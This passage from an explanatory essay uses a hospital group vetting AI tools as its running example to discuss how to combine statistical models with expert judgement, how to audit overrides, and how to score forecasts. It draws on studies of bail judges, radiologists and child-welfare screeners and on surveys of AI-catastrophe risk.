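Without the division, the odds would be 0.044, a risk of about 4%. Two alarming reports would have made the tool look safer than average. When the base rate is above 50%, skipping the division overstates the probability. In an example from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), the base rate is 80% and two experts each give odds of 8 to 1. The correct combined odds are 16 to 1, but multiplying the experts' odds gives 64 to 1.

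### Measuring what judgement adds to the model

The group can apply a warning to the model's forecast for a particular tool in the same way. A tool with a modelled risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, so a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise its risk to 50%. But this assumes that the warning contains information the model lacks. If nurses mostly warn about tools with many logged faults, and the model already uses the fault log, the calculation counts those faults twice.

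A regression can estimate the incremental value of the warnings, meaning what they add once the model's forecast is known. The group needs past tools with known outcomes, and fits:

log-odds of withdrawal for tool i = b₀ + b₁Lᵢ + b₂Jᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the model's log-odds for the tool, and Jᵢ is 1 if staff gave a warning and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b₂ measures how the risk of withdrawal differs between tools with and without a warning when the model rates them alike. If b₂ is zero, the warnings add nothing to the model, even if they predict withdrawals well on their own.

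If the warnings in the running example were unrelated to anything in the model, b₂ would be about 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6. A tool with a warning would then have six times the odds of an otherwise similar tool without one. The factor is 6 rather than 4 because a warning multiplies the odds by 4 and the lack of one multiplies them by 0.67.

The group could also set Jᵢ to the log-odds of the safety officer's forecast. Fitting the regression would then estimate how much weight to give her forecast and the model's. Coefficients of 0.7 for the model and 0.3 for the officer would give a weighted average of their log-odds, and coefficients that add up to more than 1 would extremize that average.

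Lichtendahl and colleagues fit a similar regression to forecasts of loan defaults and defective used cars, and report that it was more accurate than existing pooling methods. All the forecasts came from algorithms, so the results support the technique but can't show how much human judgement would add.

Several things can distort b₂. If the officer sees the model's forecast before she gives her own, she may partly copy it. If the group calculates forecasts for the same tools it used to build the model, those forecasts will look too accurate, and the officer's judgement will seem to add less than it does. b₂ will also be too low if her warning leads someone to repair a tool, because the tool then doesn't fail.

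The hospital group's biggest problem is having too few withdrawals. With 100 tools and 5 withdrawals, the 95% interval for the factor of 6 would run from about 0.9 to 40, so the group couldn't rule out that warnings add nothing. With 2,000 tools and 100 withdrawals, it would run from about 4 to 9. A single hospital group therefore has good reason to pool its records with those of other groups before deciding how much weight to give its staff's warnings.

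### Three ways to use judgement

The group also has to decide how much power to give the person making the judgement. It could treat her judgement as one more input to the formula, let her adjust the formula's forecast within limits, or let her override it freely.

Suppose the model estimates a tool's risk at 8%. The officer then discovers that new monitors are sending the tool blood pressures in the wrong units, so she estimates the risk at 60%.

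| Arrangement | Resulting risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input: a warning multiplies the odds by 4 | 26% | Treats a decisive fact like any other warning |
| Limited adjustment: she can at most double the odds | 15% | Too small a change for a decisive fact |
| Free override: her figure replaces the model's | 60% | A vivid but irrelevant story can have the same effect |

Using judgement as an input is the safest choice for ordinary warnings, because the formula gives each one the weight that past outcomes support. This fits the evidence from Einhorn's pathologists, whose separate observations were more useful than their overall verdicts. But no formula will have a suitable weight for a kind of fact that was absent from the data behind it. Limiting the size of the officer's adjustments prevents large mistakes, but also the large corrections for which her judgement is most needed.

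### What happened when people could override a model

#### Bail judges

The most detailed evidence on free overrides comes from bail hearings in a large US city. Judges see a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, then decide whether to release them before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether these decisions reduced misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime before the case ended.

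Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge didn't look worse just for releasing more people. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct rate in that group with the rate expected if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Nobody knows how the defendants in jail would have behaved, but because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, they could estimate this from what similar defendants did when other judges released them.

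On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed this model, so they probably knew something useful that wasn't in the records. The weaker judges did worse than the model, which suggests that the other information they used was mostly noise.

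In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

#### Child-welfare screeners

Child-welfare screeners decide which reports of possible maltreatment need a closer look. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a scoring system that had miscalculated some inputs about families' previous contact with child-welfare services. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the screeners could look up and use the correct records, so they could make better-informed decisions than they could from the faulty scores alone.

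This is good evidence for letting people correct a model's inputs, but weaker evidence for letting them overrule a model whose inputs are correct, because the screeners' advantage came from records that the formula should have used. It is also evidence of better-informed decisions, which may not mean that fewer children came to harm.

#### Radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays to assess. They varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve it.

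The AI's predictions helped the radiologists when it was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced its benefit, but counting the same evidence twice could make a radiologist less accurate than she would be without it, just as two warnings based on the same bad night could mislead the hospital group.

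They estimate that most cases are best left to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, since most of the conditions have no definitive test. If the specialists made the same mistake, it would count as correct.

#### Why the results differ

The results of the three studies are consistent once we consider what information each group of people had that the model lacked. The screeners had correct information where the model had a faulty input. The radiologists gained useful information when they saw the clinical history, but the X-ray gave them much the same evidence as it gave the AI. The judges had a lot of information that the algorithm lacked, but only a minority of judges could tell which of it mattered.

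The outcomes also differ. The bail study measured later misconduct, the radiology study measured agreement with specialists, and the child-welfare example concerns how people responded to errors. The screeners' success therefore doesn't show that they would have predicted harm better than the judges did.

Five withdrawals in two years are too few for the hospital group to identify its equivalent of the best 10% of judges and let them override the model freely. The bail study suggests that years of experience are a poor guide to who they are.

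The number of overrides is a poor guide too, because people may follow a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expect less blame if something goes wrong when they have followed a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

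### An override rule that can be audited

The hospital group can use ordinary warnings as inputs and reserve overrides for facts that the model can't take into account. It should limit the number of overrides instead of their size, so that a decisive fact can still have its full effect. For a list of 15 inspections, the rule could be:

1. **Write down the reason first.** Before seeing the model's ranking, the officer records her own forecast for each tool she may want to add. If she then decides to override the model, she writes down why before anyone inspects the tool.
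2. **Name a fact absent from the model.** The reason must be something a colleague can check, such as a change of monitors or an error in the fault log.
3. **Change at most three places.** Each tool the officer adds replaces the lowest-ranked tool still on the model's list, so she can't use an override to protect a particular tool from inspection.
4. **Score every override later.** The group follows both the tool she added and the one it replaced for two years, and compares how many of each it withdraws.

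If a fact reveals an immediate danger, the group should act at once, even if the officer has already used her three places. It should still record the case so someone can later check whether the danger was real.

The limit keeps mistakes tolerable, since one correct swap can make up for several mistaken ones, as in the broken-leg example. A fixed number of places also stops the officer from using overrides just to be stricter. In the bail system that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could recommend an override in specific situations if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. They may have seen dangers that the algorithm missed, or just wanted a lower threshold for detention. On a list of 15, the officer can't add one tool without removing another, so each override requires a judgement about which tool is riskier.

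Scoring the overrides by withdrawals will take a long time. If the tools she adds have a 20% risk of withdrawal and the ones they replace have 8%, the group would need about 130 swaps for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It will learn sooner by inspecting both tools in each swap and comparing how often it finds serious faults. If 60% of the added tools and 30% of the replaced ones have such faults, about 40 swaps would be enough.

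The written reasons are useful before then. If the officer keeps overriding the model because of changes to hospital equipment, the group can start recording those changes for all 100 tools and add them to the formula. She can then keep her three places for facts that nobody has thought to record.

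## Testing whether the judgements were any good

Scoring the safety officer's overrides tests her on only a few tools at a time. To learn whether her judgement, the panel's or the checklist gives the best inspection list, the hospital group has to apply all three to the same 100 tools and wait for the results.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose the comparison starts on 1 January 2027 and covers withdrawals over the next two years. On that day the group saves a copy of the fault log, the vendors' documents and the staff's reports, and nobody may use later information. If the panel answered in March, after a vendor had admitted a fault, the panel would look better at predicting withdrawals than a checklist completed in January.

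The group should compare the methods on the same tools. If the officer declines to judge 30 tools she hardly knows, the group should compare her forecasts with the checklist's only on the other 70. She and the panel should also answer before they see the checklist's ranking. Everyone then gives their forecasts to someone outside the safety team, who keeps them sealed until the reviewers have decided which withdrawals count.

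Even a carefully worded outcome can have borderline cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models. The wording was fixed beforehand, so nobody could choose the interpretation that suited their forecast, though someone who had predicted a restriction that month might find the result unfair.

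The group should include simple rivals as well as the methods it hopes will win:

| Forecast to beat | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| Random order | The method contains some information about risk |
| 5% for every tool | Its probabilities are more useful than the base rate |
| Order of last year's logged faults | It adds something to each tool's own history |
| The checklist | It may be worth the extra staff time |
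| The checklist with staff warnings added | It adds something beyond the warnings |

To separate the officer's judgement from what she learns on the wards, a colleague should also forecast from the saved documents alone.

The group also needs to choose its main score in advance, because with several methods and three scores, at least one method will probably do well on some score by luck. The group can inspect 15 tools, so the natural choice is the number of withdrawn tools among the 15 that each method ranks as riskiest. It can report the AUC and Brier score as well.

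### How little five withdrawals can show

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which is roughly how far a result from one sample will typically be from the true value. For h harmful tools, n harmless ones and a true AUC of A, it is:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (h − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (h × n)}

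Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen harmful tools both rank above a randomly chosen harmless one. Q₂ is the chance that one harmful tool ranks above two harmless ones. Both follow approximately from A:

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

If the true AUC is 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. With 5 withdrawals among 100 tools, the calculation is:

SE = √[(0.21 + 4 × 0.048 + 94 × 0.086) / 475] ≈ 0.13

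About 95% of results would therefore fall between 0.44 and 0.96, from slightly worse than guessing to nearly perfect. With 43 recalls among 903 devices, as in the FDA data, the standard error would be about 0.05 and the range would be 0.61 to 0.79.

Adding harmless tools would barely reduce the standard error. With 1,000 tools in the group but still only five withdrawals, it would fall from 0.134 to 0.132, because each withdrawn tool's rank would still count for a fifth of the result.

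The Brier score is just as sensitive to a single tool. In the first worked example, the team beat the base-rate forecast by 0.0040. If one of the three withdrawn tools among its first 15 had been lower on the list, the lead would have been 0.0004.

Comparing two methods on the same tools removes some of the noise, because an unusual set of withdrawals tends to help or hurt both. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) uses the correlation r between the two AUCs to reduce the standard error of their difference:

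SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose the officer's true AUC is 0.70, the checklist's is 0.80, and r is 0.5. With five withdrawals, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.13, so the officer would score higher roughly one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the checklist's advantage with a one-sided 5% test, the group would need about 50 withdrawals among 1,000 tools. It would need far more if it tested each method on different tools. Hanley and McNeil give 158 harmful and 158 harmless cases for each method.

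A single hospital group will never collect 50 withdrawals before the tools have changed greatly, so it would have to pool results with other groups or use a proxy, such as serious faults found by inspectors. If 30 of the 100 tools had such faults, the standard error of an AUC of 0.70 would be 0.06.

### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

The first worked example also assumed that inspections changed nothing. In practice, the group will fix a tool if an inspector finds something dangerous. The five harmful tools ranked 3rd, 7th, 12th, 30th and 60th. If the team inspects the top 15 and finds and repairs the faults in the three harmful ones, the record two years later will contain only two withdrawals, of the tools ranked 30th and 60th.

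| | If nobody intervenes | If the team repairs three tools |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn tools among the first 15 | 3 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| The team's Brier score | 0.0435 | 0.0255 |
| Brier score of 5% for every tool | 0.0475 | 0.0205 |

The team has prevented three harms, yet by these scores its ranking is barely better than chance and its probabilities are worse than the base rate. A team with the same ranking that prevented none of the harms would have kept its AUC of 0.80.

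*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) separates two problems that both apply here. First, the decision changes the outcome, as the repair did. Second, the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome, a problem called selective labels. If the group refuses to install a triage tool because experts warned against it, nobody learns whether the tool would have hurt anyone.

The missing outcomes also affect any model trained on the records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model predicts something narrower than its users think. If the group records faults only in the tools its officer suspected, the model learns which suspected tools have faults, but nothing directly about the tools she trusted. If the data include a few unsuspected tools, giving them extra weight can help. This doesn't work for a kind of tool that experts always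 reject, because it has no recorded outcomes.

The uncertainty can be large. Suppose vendors offer 110 tools, and the group rejects 10 because of experts' warnings. Of the 100 it installs, 5 cause harm. Had it installed all 110, between 5 and 15 could have caused harm, or 4.5% to 13.6%. The accuracy of the warnings is even less certain, since anywhere from none to all of the 10 rejected tools might have been dangerous.

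### What bail decisions can teach

Courts have the same problem with bail, because nobody sees how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Angelova and colleagues did later.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them offend. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 15 offend. To test an algorithm, the researchers use it to pick the 10 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90. If 5 of those 10 offended, jailing all 10 would have left 80 people on release, 13 of them offenders, which is 2 fewer than under the strict judge. Everyone in the calculation was released, so the researchers don't have to guess how anybody would have behaved.

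In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. No court had tried the simulated policy. The comparison in the example can also test only decisions to jail more people, so it provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would keep in jail.

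A second difficulty is that judges may have several aims. A judge who cares most about violent crime will look careless if researchers count every offence equally. Kleinberg and colleagues address this by reporting that violent crime would fall too, and that the gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. Similarly, the hospital's officer may reject a tool because it would leak private notes, and the group shouldn't count that as a failed prediction of injury.

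Not all bail studies favour algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes one in which an algorithm's recommendations were too harsh and misclassified defendants more often than judges working alone did. Comparisons between judges and algorithms also become uncertain when judges know things that the records omit. For that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible results. To get a single figure, researchers have to assume that cases with missing outcomes are no riskier than other cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed.

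Neither assumption fits the hospital group. The officer rejects a tool because she thinks it is riskier than it looks on paper, and she may reject some kinds of tool every time. The group also doesn't have multiple officers, some lenient and some strict, judging similar tools.

### Inspecting at random

The random inspections borrowed from the Gujarat experiment are a cleaner solution. If the inspector records each fault before anyone repairs it, there is evidence that a good warning was right even when it prevented harm.

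Suppose ten similar hospital groups each have 100 tools and 15 inspections. In each group, the officer chooses 12 tools and the group draws 3 at random from the other 88. The combined results might be:

| How the groups chose the tools | Inspected | With a serious fault | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' choices | 120 | 60 | 50% (41% to 59%) |
| Random draw from the rest | 30 | 6 | 20% (10% to 37%) |

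The officers can clearly pick out riskier tools, since the ones they chose had faults far more often than those drawn at random. The random draw also lets us estimate how many faulty tools they missed. If 20% of the 88 tools an officer didn't choose have serious faults, she would have missed about 18 and found 6 among the 12 she chose. That is only about a quarter of the faulty tools, but still about twice as many as 12 random inspections would find.

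Inspectors shouldn't know which tools are suspected, because they may search those tools harder and find more faults for that reason alone. The three random inspections may also find fewer faults than inspections of tools the officer chose. In this example, each random inspection has a 20% chance of finding a fault, while the officer's next choice might have had a 40% chance.

The group needs a different test for tools it never installed. It could run a rejected triage tool for a month, hide the scores from the staff treating patients, and have nurses check a random sample. This would reveal dangerous scores without exposing patients to them, but it wouldn't show how often a busy nurse would have caught the mistakes.

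### Checking forecasts of harms that haven't happened

If the vendor lets the note-taker place orders by itself, the group may have to decide before there are any outcomes to score. The group can still check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other.

Suppose the officer gives a 4% chance that a wrong order will kill a patient within two years. An hour later, she gives a 3% chance that a wrong order will kill or seriously injure one. Every death counts towards the second question too, so its probability can't be lower. This mistake is certain to cost her accuracy. If she changed both answers to 3.5%, the sum of her two squared errors would be smaller in every case:

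| What happens | Error with 4% and 3% | Error with 3.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | 0.00250 | 0.00245 |
| Serious injury but no death | 0.94250 | 0.93245 |
| A death | 1.86250 | 1.86245 |

The group can look for similar mistakes by asking about different periods or numbers of tools. The risk over five years can't be lower than the risk over two. If each of 20 note-takers has a 1% risk, the chance that at least one causes harm must be between 1% and 20%, and it is about 18% if the risks are independent. Asking related questions on different days makes these checks stricter, because people find it harder to adjust one answer to fit another.

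The checks can only identify forecasts that need more thought. A forecast can pass them and still be inaccurate. An officer who answered 40% and 50% would be consistent, even if the true risks were 1% and 2%.

### Two surveys that seem to disagree

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. The highest figure was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

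In the second, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031. This is approximate, because the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of each expert's product. Superforecasters' answers imply about 17.5%.

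At first sight these results are impossible to reconcile. An event that kills a million people also kills 50, so the chance of a catastrophe should be no higher than the chance of the smaller event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) strengthens that impression by describing the study's catastrophic outcome as an "event". But the two surveys asked different questions:

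| | Saeri and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| What has to happen | Harm from one kind of risk over five years | A single AI-driven event |
| Who answered | AI risk specialists, each rating only risks they knew about | AI experts, with superforecasters and the public reported separately |
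| How they answered | 100 points divided among five levels of severity | A probability by 2050, with likely dates if the event happens |
| Published figure | Mean | Median |

Intangible harm could explain much of the gap. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, gives the collapse of democratic norms and of privacy as examples. Either could count as catastrophic in the first survey but not in the second if it killed no one and caused no measurable loss.

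Gradual losses could also matter. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. A risk that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years with no single disaster. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, although that figure isn't limited to crime involving AI.

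The answer format may also have raised the first survey's numbers. An expert with no idea how severe a risk was might put 20 of the 100 points on each of the five levels, which would give catastrophe a probability of 20%. Suppose 40% of the panel did this and the rest gave catastrophe 3%. The mean would be about 10%, although no expert gave that figure, and the median would be 3%. The experts can't all have spread their points evenly, because the averages differ between risks and six were below 10%.

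Different experts rated different risks, with 34 to 163 rating each one. If weapons specialists are gloomier than privacy specialists, weapons will rank higher even if the dangers are equal. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th in the specialists' severity ratings, but 8th when the whole panel chose its top three concerns from the full list. Asking everyone to rate a few of the same risks would show how much the ranking depends on who answered.

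Changing a threshold can change a forecast a lot. In January 2025, the community forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was 75% for an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That is consistent with 15% for the Forecasting Research Institute's event only if there is at least a 60% chance of a malfunction that costs between $1 billion and $100 billion and kills fewer than 50 people. A 60% chance seems high, so the two groups probably also disagree about the risk.

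### Whether such numbers are worth having

Saeri and colleagues make a reasonable case for surveying specialists. They needed people who could tell 24 technical risks apart, and general forecasters may lack that knowledge. They acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried. They also explain that forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, partly because the tournament questions were about far larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people.

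Their claim that the results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude" is weaker support, because any forecast from about 2% to 100% is within an order of magnitude of 21.5%. That range includes both risks a regulator might ignore and risks that might lead it to ban a system.

Their use of the figures is also in tension with how they describe them. They present the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and call 10% a descriptive reference level. But they then argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, citing guidelines for dams among others. That argument only works if the 10% is roughly right. The survey is good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried, which may justify action by itself, but it can't show that a risk has crossed a numerical safety limit.

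In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) objects more generally to numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe. The usual way to hold forecasters to account is to set a deadline and wait, but if a prediction that everyone will die came true, nobody would be left to check it. He adds that people make predictions for many reasons, including to attract attention, and that even an accurate number can miss what matters. A mainframe manufacturer once forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. A hospital group could likewise predict its total number of AI errors correctly and still be unprepared for the one tool that causes most of them.

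The objection is strongest against a single figure for a distant disaster. Harford himself sees value in forecasts of smaller losses, because we can observe those losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected the FBI to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. If the reported figure is $45 billion, we will know, without waiting until 2050, that both forecasts were too low.

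The hospital group can do the same before it lets the note-taker place orders. It could ask each panel member how likely the tool is to kill someone, and also how many of its orders doctors will cancel in the first month of a supervised trial. If a member expects 10 cancelled orders and doctors cancel 200, the group has good reason to ask for a new estimate of the risk of death before continuing the trial.
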